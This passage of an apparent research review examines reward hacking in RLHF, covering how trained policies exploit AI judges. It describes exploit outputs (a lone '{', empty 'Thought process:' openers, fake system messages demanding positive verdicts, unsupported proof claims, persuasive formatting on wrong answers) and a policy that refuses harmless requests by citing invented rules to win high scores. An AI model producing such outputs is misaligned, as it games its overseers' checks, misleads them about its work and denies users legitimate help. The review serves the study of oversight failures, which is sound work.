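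The evidence has a bigger gap for router drift. Language models also scored all three benchmarks, and the paper does not report how often the preference model was right about the pairs it decided during training. Even at the lowest threshold, those pairs made up 81.7% of the total. The policy could have improved overall while learning to exploit some of the preference model's errors on them.

### The share behind a fixed threshold

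A threshold of 1.35 sent 24.1% of RewardBench pairs and 26.7% of RM-Bench pairs to DeepSeek-R1, but only 6.6% of the pairs in training. At 1.30, the shares were 42.5%, 44.1% and 9.0%. A team that used the RewardBench share to budget for training at 1.30 would have expected nearly 50,000 calls, but the actual number was 10,522.

The paper doesn't explain the difference. One likely reason is that the benchmarks contain a lot of maths, code and deliberately misleading pairs, while the training prompts were probably closer to the everyday requests in HelpSteer2-Preference. The low share shows only that fewer of the training pairs were far from the preference model's data, not that the model was more accurate on them.

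The share can also change within a run, because the policy's answers change while the threshold stays fixed. Xu and colleagues report only totals for whole runs, so we can't tell how much it changed. Such changes mattered in practice because their access to DeepSeek-R1 allowed 200 requests a minute, and at a threshold of 1.20 each batch of 256 prompts needed about 276. They suggest adjusting the threshold during training to keep the number of requests within the limit.

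Raising the threshold would control the cost by changing which pairs go to the judge. Suppose 10% of pairs have an uncertainty above 1.30 at the start, and the policy's outputs then become less familiar until 30% do. Raising the threshold until only 10% exceed it again restores the budget, but the preference model alone now decides the other 20%, which would have gone to the judge under the old threshold. The router would let the preference model decide more uncertain pairs just as the policy moved away from the data. A team would be more tempted to raise the threshold if people were the expensive source, because it can't hire and train new annotators in the middle of a run.

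### Wrong answers that look familiar

The more serious weakness is that u can be low even when the preference model is consistently wrong, a problem RLTHF's trusted labels share. If the model overrates a kind of answer that is common in its training data, new answers of that kind will have a low u, and the router will use the inflated scores.

The RM-Bench results show that such errors are common on difficult pairs. Routing 44.1% of the whole benchmark to DeepSeek-R1 raised accuracy on the hard pairs from 44.9% to 65.3%, but DeepSeek-R1 alone scored 78.9%. Both systems use DeepSeek-R1's verdict on the routed pairs, so apart from any randomness in its answers, the difference must come from pairs that the router left to the preference model. On roughly 14% or more of the hard pairs, then, the router left the pair to the preference model, which was wrong where DeepSeek-R1 would have been right.

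The results on RewardBench's safety pairs support the same conclusion. Sending a random 42.5% of all pairs to the judge gave 91.6% accuracy on the safety pairs, while uncertainty routing gave only 90.0%, close to the 89.4% with no routing. The likely reason is that the safety pairs looked familiar, so uncertainty routing sent few of them to the judge. This result is weak evidence on its own, because uncertainty routing did better on RM-Bench's safety pairs. But on their conference poster, Xu and colleagues also report an overall correlation between uncertainty and accuracy of only −0.21 on RewardBench and −0.23 on RM-Bench. Errors are more common among uncertain pairs, but many also occur on pairs that are not especially uncertain.

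A different uncertainty estimate might find more of them. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways of attaching uncertainty to reward models, including one whose formula closely resembles SNGP's. It gives each answer a range of plausible scores and calls a prediction "confident false" when the ranges for two answers don't overlap and the ranking is wrong. These are the errors a router like this one would let through. No method was best across all model sizes and datasets, and starting from a model already trained to score answers often mattered more than the choice of method. The comparison used fixed benchmarks, so it doesn't show how well any of the methods would work while a policy trains against them.

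Using the size of the score difference, as RLTHF does, doesn't solve the problem either. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested this on a related task, in which GPT-5 scored four answers to each prompt and the program kept the highest-scoring one. For a quarter of the prompts, the program could use reference scores instead. Choosing the prompts where GPT-5's top two scores were closest gave an average quality of 0.796. Choosing them at random gave 0.795, and a perfect choice would have given 0.834.

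The gap between scores worked poorly partly because GPT-5 used only about twenty different scores, so its top two answers were nearly always tied. A large gap was also ambiguous. It could mean an easy prompt with an obvious winner, or a hard prompt on which GPT-5 had scored an answer highly because of some superficial feature, and in the second case its mistakes were more serious. Asking GPT-5 for a confidence interval worked better. On a subset of 500 prompts, routing the ones with the widest intervals captured 26% of the gain that a perfect choice of prompts would have brought, compared with 5% for the gap between scores. Most of the serious errors still went uncorrected. Landesberg trained no policy, so the experiment had no training pressure pushing answers towards those errors.

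Reinforcement learning does push in that direction, as with the assured wrong answers in the first section. In Xu and colleagues' setup, flaws that only work in unfamiliar answers will often reach DeepSeek-R1, so training should tend to favour flaws that work in familiar-looking answers. This is an inference from how the router works, since the experiment did not track individual flaws.

Nor would it help to drop the judge and simply lower the reward on uncertain answers. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a rule for doing this. If the plausible rewards for an answer follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², training should use

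μ − σ²/(2β),

where β is the weight of the KL penalty. With β at 0.25, a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the reward falls from 1 to 0.5. This costs no judge calls, but it penalises a good unfamiliar answer as much as a bad one, whereas a router gives the good answer a chance to win. And as Hahami and colleagues point out, the correction is only useful if the variance tracks what the reward model really doesn't know. If it comes from disagreement among ten reward models and all ten share the same mistake, the variance is zero and the wrong answer keeps its full reward.

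### Keeping the router fixed, and bringing in people

The preference model, the matrix M and the threshold stay fixed throughout training, which helps against router drift. Because u measures distance from a fixed set of human-labelled pairs, it will tend to rise if the policy starts to write strange text, and the router will then send more of the policy's answers to the judge. A router based on a table of past agreement rates wouldn't react this way. The protection from u also depends on the threshold staying fixed, which is another reason to be wary of adjusting it to save money.

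The disadvantage is that the router learns nothing from the run. The program uses each DeepSeek-R1 verdict for one policy update and then never again. If the policy keeps producing the same unfamiliar kind of answer, the router has to call the judge every time, and the preference model never gets better at scoring such answers. Xu and colleagues describe feeding the verdicts back into the preference model as a natural extension, but they did not try it. A later section covers routers that are updated during training.

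They also suggest sending the most uncertain samples to human annotators, which could add human preferences on kinds of answer that the original data lacked. But replacing DeepSeek-R1 with people in the loop would be impractical. At a threshold of 1.20, they would have to compare about 280 pairs before each of the run's 76 batches could update the policy. At Lambert's figure of a dollar or more per label, labels for the whole run would cost more than $21,000. Collecting them in occasional rounds would be more practical, though the policy would keep changing between rounds.

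Those labels would also all come from pairs above the threshold. To measure the error among the familiar-looking pairs below it, the developers would have to add some randomly chosen pairs.

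## Which of a judge's flaws a policy finds first

A developer worried about confidently wrong verdicts could test the AI judge before training, list the kinds of bad output it accepts, and have people check outputs of those kinds. But judges tend to have many flaws, and a policy may exploit only one or two, not always the ones that look worst on the list.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, studied judges that compare a policy's answer to a maths problem with the reference answer. They fine-tuned a small open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, to make it a better judge, and its accuracy on a fixed set of answers improved. But after about 450 iterations of training against this judge, a 7B policy began to answer with a lone "{" or a long string of gibberish, which the judge accepted. The original model accepted empty symbols 23.6% of the time, compared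 with 29.5% for the fine-tuned version, and accepted gibberish about twice as often as the fine-tuned version did. Yet the policy trained against the original model never exploited these flaws. Huang and colleagues suspected that their policies weren't strong enough to do so.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested a more specific explanation. A policy gains reward from a flaw only when it writes the bad output and the judge accepts it, so they measured how often each happened before training and multiplied the two rates.

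### Exposure

The policy's propensity for a kind of output is the share of its outputs that are of that kind. The judge's false-positive rate is the share of bad outputs of that kind that it accepts. Exposure is the product of the two. Lyu and colleagues usually state it per training step:

exposure = outputs per step × propensity × false-positive rate.

The runs sampled 256 outputs per step. In one starting policy, 2.46% of outputs were little more than a symbol such as "{", and the judge accepted "{" on 69% of problems, which gives an exposure of about 4.3 rewarded outputs per step. "Thought process:" with no work after it made up only 0.66% of outputs, and the judge accepted it on 86% of problems, for an exposure of about 1.5. Testing only the judge would make "Thought process:" look like the bigger risk, although the policy would at first be rewarded about three times as often for "{".

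Reading only the policy's outputs can mislead too. In 1.87% of its outputs, another starting policy wrote a fake system message demanding a positive verdict, and in 1.40% it claimed without support that its answer was provably correct. But the judge accepted 30% of the fake messages and 90% of the unsupported claims, so the claims had more than twice the exposure (frequency times acceptance rate).

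### Making rare flaws common enough to study

The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, trained on math problems with whole-number answers. A rule-based checker compared each final answer with the reference to get a gold label, the verdict treated as true. The policy's reward came only from the judge, not from the gold label. Each run lasted 300 steps of GRPO, with eight answers to each of 32 prompts per step and no KL penalty.

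Lyu and colleagues tracked 14 kinds of worthless answer. Thirteen of them, including gibberish, instructions to the grader and verdict words such as "True", came from Huang and colleagues. The fourteenth, openers such as "Thought process:", came from *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The judges already had the flaws that these answers exploit, whereas *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) injected biases deliberately.

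Only 19 of 174,760 responses sampled from the policy matched any of the patterns on their own, so even a judge that accepted them all would have given less than 0.03 rewards per step. Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples (6, 24 or 80 of them), and they rotated these doses across three versions of the policy so that every pattern had each dose once. Propensity and the false-positive rate can rise and fall together in ordinary training, for example when a judge accepts a format that the policy favours, and this design kept them separate.

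They then measured each judge's false-positive rates on 471 problems and each policy's propensities on 4,000 samples per set of problems, and recorded the exposures before training.

The 36 main runs used seven judges. Twenty-four runs tested four of the judges on hard and easy problems, with three seeds for each combination. Nine tested the other three judges on hard problems, and three were controls without seeded patterns. The original policy had succeeded on the hard problems in one or two of eight attempts, and on the easy ones in five to seven.

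Every ten steps, the policy answered 100 separate problems twice. For each pattern, Lyu and colleagues counted the matching answers that the judge approved even though the gold label marked them wrong. They recorded an exploitation event when a pattern's count was at least ten answers out of 200 above its starting value at two evaluations in a row, and they dated the onset to the first of the two. Measuring the rise from the starting value kept the judge's ordinary errors from counting as exploitation.

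### What the starting exposure predicted

Twelve of the 33 seeded runs had an exploitation event, all on hard problems. The table shows how well each measure picked the pattern that the policy exploited first, and how well it separated exploited from unexploited patterns in the 24 runs with the four core judges.

| Measure taken before training | First exploited pattern ranked highest | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
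| Exposure | 12 of 12 runs | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Propensity alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen exploited pattern scores higher than a randomly chosen unexploited one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The false-positive rate does nearly as well as exposure on this measure, probably because many comparisons are easy. The policy won't exploit a pattern that the judge almost never accepts, and the false-positive rate alone is enough to predict that. It is much less useful for distinguishing among patterns that the judge often accepts. In five of the 12 runs, the first exploited pattern ranked first on the product of the two factors but on neither factor alone.

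A judge's overall accuracy had an AUROC of 0.379 as a predictor of exploitation, which means that more accurate judges were slightly more likely to be exploited. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge was right on 97.9% of the policy's own answers, compared with 93.3% for the model it was fine-tuned from. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three seeds and the original model in one.

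These two judges also show how an average can hide a flaw. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the judges' false-positive rates for empty symbols as a group were only six percentage points apart. For "{" alone, Lyu and colleagues measured 63% for the fine-tuned judge and 13% for the original. Reinforcement learning rewards the particular string that the policy writes, so a router that stored one figure for "empty symbols" would badly underestimate how often the fine-tuned judge wrongly accepts "{". This is the problem of selection within a group from the first section.

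The 12 runs are not fully independent, because they start from only three fine-tuned policies. The seeded patterns also made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. Lyu and colleagues therefore added six runs, each with its own starting policy and only two seeded patterns. In each of these runs, exposure favoured one pattern, while propensity or the false-positive rate favoured the other. The seeded patterns made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples, which is closer to what could plausibly happen by accident. Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez (2026) found in *Countdown-Code* that 1% contamination of the fine-tuning data was enough for exploits to resurface during reinforcement learning.

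| Judge | Seeded patterns | False-positive rates | Starting exposures | First event | Later event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of authority; claim of proof | 61%; 90% | 3.33; 1.35 | Authority, step 60 | None |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of authority; claim of proof | 61%; 90% | 3.37; 0.89 | Authority, step 50 | Proof, step 70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{"; "Thought process:" | 69%; 86% | 4.33; 1.46 | "{", step 40 | "Thought process:", step 50 |
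| Qwen2.5-7B | "{"; "Thought process:" | 69%; 86% | 4.55; 1.24 | "{", step 40 | "Thought process:", step 170 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of proof; fake system message | 90%; 30% | 3.23; 1.43 | Proof, step 60 | None |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of proof; fake system message | 90%; 30% | 3.66; 1.55 | Proof, step 50 | None |

The policy found the pattern with the higher exposure first every time. Going by the false-positive rate alone would have predicted the wrong pattern in the first four cases, and going by propensity alone would have done so in the last two.

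Exposure also roughly predicts when exploitation begins. In the main runs, each exploited pattern had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times before its event. If a policy needs a few hundred rewards for a pattern before it starts exploiting it, doubling the pattern's exposure should roughly halve the wait. The curve fitted to the main runs has about that shape, with onset near step 138 for an exposure of 2 and near step 68 for an exposure of 4.

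The predicted timing is much less precise than the ranking. For a predicted onset at step 62, the 90% window ran from step 33 to step 117. All six first events in the table fell within their windows, but they came early, at 0.62 to 0.73 of the predicted time. Exposure describes the starting policy, but a pattern's propensity grows as soon as training begins to reward it.

Comparing training set-ups is harder still. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 runs on coding problems with a known loophole, and defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the outputs were exploits. An answer that passed the loophole's weaker check earned full reward, so the starting rate of exploits in these runs is close to exposure. Yet a policy with a higher starting rate sometimes took longer to reach onset. With the same starting policy, the order of the prompts, the learning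 rate and the number of samples per prompt all changed the timing, and repeated runs of one set-up also differed. Lyu and colleagues held most of these choices fixed, so their result is good evidence that exposure can rank the flaws within a run, but not that it can rank one team's training run against another's.

### Why exploitation needed hard problems

Twelve pairs of runs differed only in the difficulty of their problems. In seven pairs, the policy exploited a pattern on the hard problems but none on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened. Early in training, the judges accepted 14.7% of the pattern answers on both sets, so they weren't easier to fool on hard problems.

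The way GRPO computes advantages explains part of the difference. Let q be the share of a group's eight answers that the judge accepts. An accepted answer has reward 1 and the group's average is q, so its advantage is 1 − q divided by the group's standard deviation. Using the sample standard deviation, √(8q(1 − q)/7), this becomes

advantage of an accepted answer = √(7(1 − q)/(8q)).

(The first section used the population standard deviation, which makes the advantages slightly larger.)

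In the first ten steps, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of answers on hard problems and 61% to 67% on easy ones. The advantage of an accepted exploit is about 1.81 on hard problems (q = 0.21) and about 0.70 on easy ones (q = 0.64), so each one counts about 2.6 times as much on hard problems. In GRPO variants that don't divide by the standard deviation, the ratio would still be about 2.2.

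When the judge accepts fewer answers to a problem, an exploit among them gets a larger share of the update. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that with rewards of 0 and 1, the update is proportional to the group's standard deviation. The standard deviation is 0.43 when the judge accepts two of eight answers and 0.48 when it accepts five. The update for the harder problem is therefore slightly smaller, but it promotes two answers instead of five.

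The factor of 2.6 can't be the whole explanation, though. Some patterns on easy problems had exposures as high as 9.4 and still didn't spread. Dividing 9.4 by 2.6 leaves 3.6, and patterns with lower exposures than that took off on hard problems. The missing piece is the negative advantage that a pattern gets whenever the judge rejects it. Averaged over acceptances and rejections, a pattern's advantage is proportional to

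(false-positive rate − q)/√(q(1 − q)).

A pattern that the judge accepts 61% of the time gets an average advantage of about +0.98 on hard problems, where q is 0.21, and about −0.06 on easy ones, where q is 0.64. On the easy problems it earns slightly fewer rewards than the average answer, so training makes it a little less common. When Lyu and colleagues multiplied propensity by the average advantage, the AUROC rose from 0.974 to 0.993, mainly because the new score ranked the harmless patterns on easy problems lower.

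*Checking the Checkers* (2026) notes that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives. More exactly, GRPO amplifies whatever the judge accepts more often than the policy's average answer. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar rule by treating GRPO as a form of natural selection, in which types of answer with above-average reward become more common and the others become rarer.

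By that rule, correct answers should beat "{" when each problem is taken separately. The original policy was right 16.6% of the time on the hard problems, and the judges accept nearly all correct answers, whereas one of these judges accepted "{" only 69% of the time. Correct answers probably lose anyway because "{" is the same answer to every problem. A reward for it on one problem makes it more likely on all the others, while learning to solve one problem may do little for the next. Lyu and colleagues did not test this, but Deng and colleagues' simulator, which estimates how a reward on one prompt affects the others, gives it some support. The prompts it identified as spreading exploits most strongly had produced crude shortcuts such as hard-coded outputs.

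A result from Zhang (2026), *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, also fits this explanation. Zhang trained small coding models with ordinary test suites, averaging about three tests per task, that accept some wrong programs. A check before training predicted quite well which tasks would produce false rewards, with a rank correlation of 0.80 between predicted and actual false rewards. But the share of rewarded wrong programs did not grow over 400 steps. In the largest category of errors, all 55 wrong programs were different. They looked like honest mistakes specific to their tasks, with no common trick that the policy could reuse. Exposure therefore seems to predict growth mainly when the policy can exploit the same flaw across tasks.

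Lyu and colleagues did not train on problems from a single source, and the mix of source datasets differed between their two sets of problems, so difficulty may not be the only thing that separated the sets. However, Deng and colleagues found something similar in code, where training on easy problems first brought on exploitation earlier than many other orderings did. They suggest that this ordering left the hard problems together at the end, when few correct answers were available to compete with the exploits.

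This makes the policy's success rate on a prompt useful for routing, along with the judge's reliability. Human labels will probably help more on prompts the policy rarely solves.

### When a second flaw takes over

Starting exposure predicted only the first exploit. The first four runs in the table above each paired a common pattern with a rarer one that the judge accepted more often. In three of them, the rarer pattern had its own event 10, 20 or 130 steps after the common pattern's, and it had replaced the common pattern by step 300. The rarer pattern's starting exposure in those three runs was between 0.89 and 1.46. In the main runs, every pattern that had an event started at 1.92 or higher, so a developer who used those runs to set a cut-off would have ignored the rarer pattern.

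The average-advantage formula explains the change. At the start of the runs with Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, the judge accepted a little over 20% of all answers. It accepted "{" 69% of the time and "Thought process:" 86% of the time, both far above that average, but "{" was rewarded more often because the policy wrote it more often. As "{" filled the groups, the average acceptance rate rose towards 69%, and "{" lost its advantage over the typical answer. "Thought process:" was still 17 points above the average, so it kept growing and displaced "{".

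A takeover also requires the second pattern to survive until then. In the run without a takeover, the policy had already stopped claiming proof. In the last two runs in the table, the first winner also had the higher false-positive rate, and nothing overtook it. So propensity matters most early in a run, when each flaw competes with ordinary answers, and the false-positive rate matters more once the flaws compete with each other.

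The 86% measured for "Thought process:" before training still holds at step 300, but a ranking of which flaws need human attention goes out of date. In the quickest of these runs, the first event came at step 40 and the second at step 50. A team that refitted its router every 100 steps would have missed both, and by step 100 the policy would have been well into its second exploit.

### Blocking the first flaw moves exploitation elsewhere

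Lyu and colleagues also repeated four of the main runs with a rule that rejected one pattern regardless of the judge's verdict, as a developer might do after discovering an exploit. In two of these runs, the rule blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, which was not the one the policy had exploited first. The policy exploited the same pattern as before, so the rule had targeted the wrong flaw.

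The other two runs blocked the pattern the policy had originally exploited. This delayed the first event by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other, and the policy then exploited a different pattern. In one case, it was the pattern with the next-highest exposure, as predicted. In the other, the predicted pattern was a fake system message, which the judge accepted 30% of the time. But the judge accepted 26% of the policy's answers overall, so the fake message had almost no advantage, and the policy exploited a claim of authority instead.

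A router that sends a newly discovered exploit to people works much like this rule, except that it may catch only some of the cases. No one has tested exposure with a router, but the formula extends easily. If people reject the exploits they see, then

exposure under routing = exposure × share of the pattern left to the judge.

For one policy, "{" had an exposure of 4.33 and "Thought process:" had one of 1.46. If the router sent 70% of the "{" answers to people and none of the other answers, the exposure of "{" would fall to about 1.3, and "Thought process:" would become more dangerous. Having people check for one flaw can thus change which flaw the policy finds next. The developers would have to recalculate the exposures after every change to the router, using new samples from the current policy.

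### Seeded patterns and real judges

All of Lyu and colleagues' training evidence comes from 300-step runs of one 1.5B policy on problems with whole-number answers. Their detectors checked for 14 known patterns, so a stronger policy might find an exploit that the detectors would miss. Measuring exposure also requires a list of suspected flaws first.

The seeding is the biggest artificial element. None of the three unseeded control runs had an exploitation event. Extending the fitted timing curve to the policy's natural exposure of less than 0.03 gives an onset after more than 10,000 steps, but this is far outside the range of the data and shouldn't be taken as a forecast.

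Other policies have found such flaws without seeding, as Huang and colleagues' 7B policy did. Zhao and colleagues discovered the reasoning openers when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy's responses had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens, but the judge, the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept accepting them.

Su (2026), *When the Judge Gets Played*, reports that one of 16 training runs suddenly improved at around step 400, according to its GPT-4o judge. On a sample of 150 factual questions, the judge accepted 31.3% of that policy's answers, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer. The policy had learned to add headings, bullet points and sections of supposed context. The judge also favored this style in the other models' answers. When Su had GPT-4o reformat them without changing their content, the judge's acceptance rate rose by 7 to 13 points. Only one of the 16 policies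 had learned to exploit this weakness, which fits the idea that propensity matters. But nobody measured the propensities beforehand, so the result doesn't test whether exposure would have identified the right run.

Judges also differ widely in how often they accept these strings, and newer judges are not always better. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, accepted a lone "{" on 84.7% of problems and almost nothing else on the list. Qwen3.8-27B, from the same series and year, accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of problems, "True" on 0.4%, and none of the other strings. Lyu and colleagues didn't train against Qwen3.8-27B because even its highest exposure would have been below 0.17. Its low acceptance rates show that it resists the 14 strings tested, but a policy might still find another output that it accepts.

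The same judge model can also have very different false-positive rates in different setups. Lyu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct accepted "Thought process:" on 86% of their maths problems. When Zhao and colleagues tested the same model and phrase on two collections of general reasoning questions, the rates were 11.7% and 20.3%. They used a different judging prompt as well as different questions, so it isn't clear which mattered more. A router built on one team's measurements could therefore be badly wrong for another team using the same judge, or for the same team after it rewrites the prompt.

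## Policies that win over strong judges without doing better work

Many of the judges that accepted a lone "{" were small models. Leaving the AI-judged region without human labels can still be risky if a team uses a much stronger judge, or has a strong judge check a weaker one. In two cases from 2026, a policy learned to write poor outputs that a large, capable model rated highly.

### A language model in the role of the truth

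Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, studied open-ended requests, which have no answer key. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, as a "gold-standard" judge and treated its 0-to-9 scores as the truth. They trained smaller judges to imitate those scores, then trained policies against the smaller judges. Finally, they used gpt-oss-120b to score the policies' answers to 1,000 new requests.

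The smaller judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, fine-tuned on about 164,000 scored responses. The non-reasoning judges learned to output a score immediately. The reasoning judges first learned to reproduce gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well as its score, a step known as distillation. They then went through reinforcement learning, in which a valid score earned

1 − (predicted score − gold score)²/81

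and an invalid one earned −1. A judge that gave a 7 where gpt-oss-120b gave a 9 would get about 0.95. This stage mainly fixed formatting, cutting the share of malformed verdicts from 5–10% to less than 1%.

Liu and colleagues trained three policies, based on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. Most policies eventually got close to the maximum score from their judge, whichever type of judge it was.

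The scores from gpt-oss-120b were very different. For policies trained against non-reasoning judges, they rose for a while and then fell, which is the usual pattern of over-optimisation. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the decline, but even the 14B judge didn't prevent it. Adding a KL penalty to the runs with that judge didn't help either, at any of four weights from 0.001 to 0.1.

For policies trained against the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, scores from gpt-oss-120b rose slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, then much faster. A team that relied on gpt-oss-120b to check its training would have concluded that the reasoning judges had solved the problem.

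### What the high-scoring policies wrote

Liu and colleagues then read outputs from the Llama policy that had trained against the 4B reasoning judge. In all 100 examples they inspected, the policy refused a harmless request, such as one for an essay about good habits, by citing a rule it had made up. It then added text that looked like a separate, favorable assessment of the refusal.

In the example Liu and colleagues print, gpt-oss-120b treated the invented rule as real and gave a score of 9. They had already instructed it to give very low scores to outputs designed to win high ones, because earlier runs had produced such outputs. They rewrote the instructions several times to target this particular strategy, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

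The strategy also worked on a judge from outside the experiment. Arena-Hard-V2, a newer version of the benchmark used in the uncertainty-routing experiment, uses GPT-4.1 to compare each answer with a baseline model's. On creative writing, the Llama policy scored 89.6% against Gemini 2.0 Flash, higher than Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini. On hard prompts, which include programming and maths, it scored 39.1% against o3-mini.

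A second Llama policy, trained against an 8B reasoning judge that compares pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. One of its tricks was to restate the user's request with extra requirements that its own answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's own requirements and so preferred the policy's answer.

The policies based on Qwen models did worse on the benchmark, so training against a reasoning judge doesn't always produce exploits that transfer this widely. But by training against a 4B judge, an 8B policy learned to exploit a weakness in two much stronger models, neither of which scored its outputs during training.

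### Similar agreement, opposite outcomes

Before training any policy, Liu and colleagues measured how well each judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b on existing responses. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 100 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning | 87.8 | Rise, then fall |
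| 14B, non-reasoning, with scoring criteria written by gpt-oss-120b | 89.7 | Rise, then fall |
| 4B, reasoning, without distillation | 85.1 | Rise, then fall |
| 4B, reasoning, with distillation | 85.9 | Keep rising |
| 8B, reasoning, with distillation | 89.3 | Keep rising |

Agreement doesn't distinguish the judges whose policies declined from those whose policies kept rising. The two 4B judges differ in agreement by less than one point, and the judge with the highest agreement is one whose policies declined. A router based on these figures would have relied on all five judges about equally.

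Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the reasoning of the gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, is essential for training an effective judge. The outputs suggest a less flattering explanation: distillation copied the gold judge's flaws along with its standards. Low scores from the gold judge would expose a policy that exploited a flaw found only in its own judge, but not one that exploited a flaw both judges share, because both would score it highly. The experiment wasn't designed to test this explanation, which also can't account for the results with GPT-4.1, because its reasoning wasn't used in the distillation.

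### Wrong answers in a format that GPT-4o liked

The second case is the policy from the previous section that learned to add headings, bullet points and "Key context" sections. *When the Judge Gets Played* reports that Su noticed an odd training curve while comparing mixtures of rewards for a different project. For about 400 steps, the GPT-4o judge accepted around 5% of a Qwen3-4B policy's answers to SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. Over the next few hundred steps, the acceptance rate rose to about 95%.

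The same model judged both the training answers and the SimpleQA answers, so an exploit learned in training could also raise the SimpleQA score. The rise looked like a general improvement in factual knowledge because SimpleQA was not part of the training data. Testing on new questions can detect whether a policy has memorised its training set, but not whether it has learned an exploit that works on the judge whatever the question.

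The GPT-4o judge was also given the correct answer each time, which makes this case more worrying than Liu and colleagues' open-ended requests, where the judge had nothing to compare the output with.

Su first searched the responses for the reference answer. GPT-4o had accepted about 31% of the 150-question sample from the previous section, taken at the end of training, and 85% of those accepted responses didn't contain the reference answer. The untrained model's responses contained it slightly more often than the trained policy's. The post doesn't explain why GPT-4o's acceptance rate on this sample is so far below the 95% on the training curve.

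Judging the same responses five more times gave acceptance rates between 32% and 34%, and 95% to 97% of individual verdicts were the same every time. Repeated judging is a common way to estimate a judge's confidence, but here it would have made the wrong verdicts look reliable.

Su repeated the reformatting test from the previous section, using a newer OpenAI model to rewrite the answers. The other policies' scores rose by 12 to 17 points, but the exploiting policy's fell by 1.3 points on SimpleQA and 5.3 on HotpotQA, the questions it had trained on. Its own format was already about as persuasive as the new one.

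Su then replaced the judge's long grading prompt, which had worked examples and detailed rules, with a five-line instruction to check whether the two answers mean the same thing. The new judge also runs at temperature 0, which makes its verdicts nearly deterministic. Su has since trained many more policies and has not seen the problem again.

That is encouraging but fairly weak evidence that the new prompt fixed the problem, because only one of the original 16 runs had gone wrong. If each new run had the same 1-in-16 chance of going wrong, there would be a 36% chance that 16 new runs were all clean, and it would take about 47 runs to bring that chance below 5%. The post doesn't include the number of new runs or a repeat of the reformatting test with the new prompt. Su also uses the new judge for both training and evaluation, so a gradual exploit could look like ordinary progress.

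### How much a second opinion is worth

A developer without human labels might trust the region where two AI judges agree. How much this helps depends on how often they make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this on pairs of answers with trusted labels. Ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, had an average error correlation of 0.21. For the purpose of estimating an average error rate, n judges with correlation ρ are worth about

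n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones, which here is 3.5.

More accurate judges had more strongly correlated errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs, but their error correlation was 0.56. At that correlation, two judges that are each wrong 8% of the time would both be wrong on about 4.8% of pairs, compared with 0.64% if their errors were independent. Keeping only the verdicts on which they agree would therefore reduce the error rate from 8% to about 5.1%, compared with 0.75% if their errors were independent.

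Some of this correlation may come from wrong labels, since accurate judges will all disagree with the label on a mislabelled pair. If 4% of the labels were wrong, and the judges otherwise made independent errors on 4% of pairs, their measured correlation would be about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues deliberately flipped up to 10% of the labels and found little change, but they report this for the ten weaker judges, which make far more errors of their own.

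Other evidence does suggest that the shared errors are real. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that errors were more correlated among more accurate models, and among models with the same developer or base architecture. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model judges with decision models, which are cheaper and faster. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, so passing cases from one kind of judge to the other helped little. Disagreement among the human raters may explain part of that result too.

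A second judge with more independent errors doesn't solve the problem if that judge is weak. In Hossain and colleagues' data, the errors of frontier models and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07, but the open models were right about 66% of the time. Given those figures, a frontier judge and an open one would disagree on about 35% of pairs, which would be expensive to have people review, and about 5.5% of the verdicts they agreed on would still be wrong.

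### Training against one judge can fool the others

These correlations come from fixed sets of answers. A policy in training can make them worse by producing more of the outputs that several judges get wrong. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a Qwen3-4B model judge its own answers to school maths problems without the reference answers, and trained it with DPO to prefer the answers it had accepted. The model had to answer without extended reasoning, which kept its accuracy at about 20%. After two rounds, it accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, but its accuracy had not improved.

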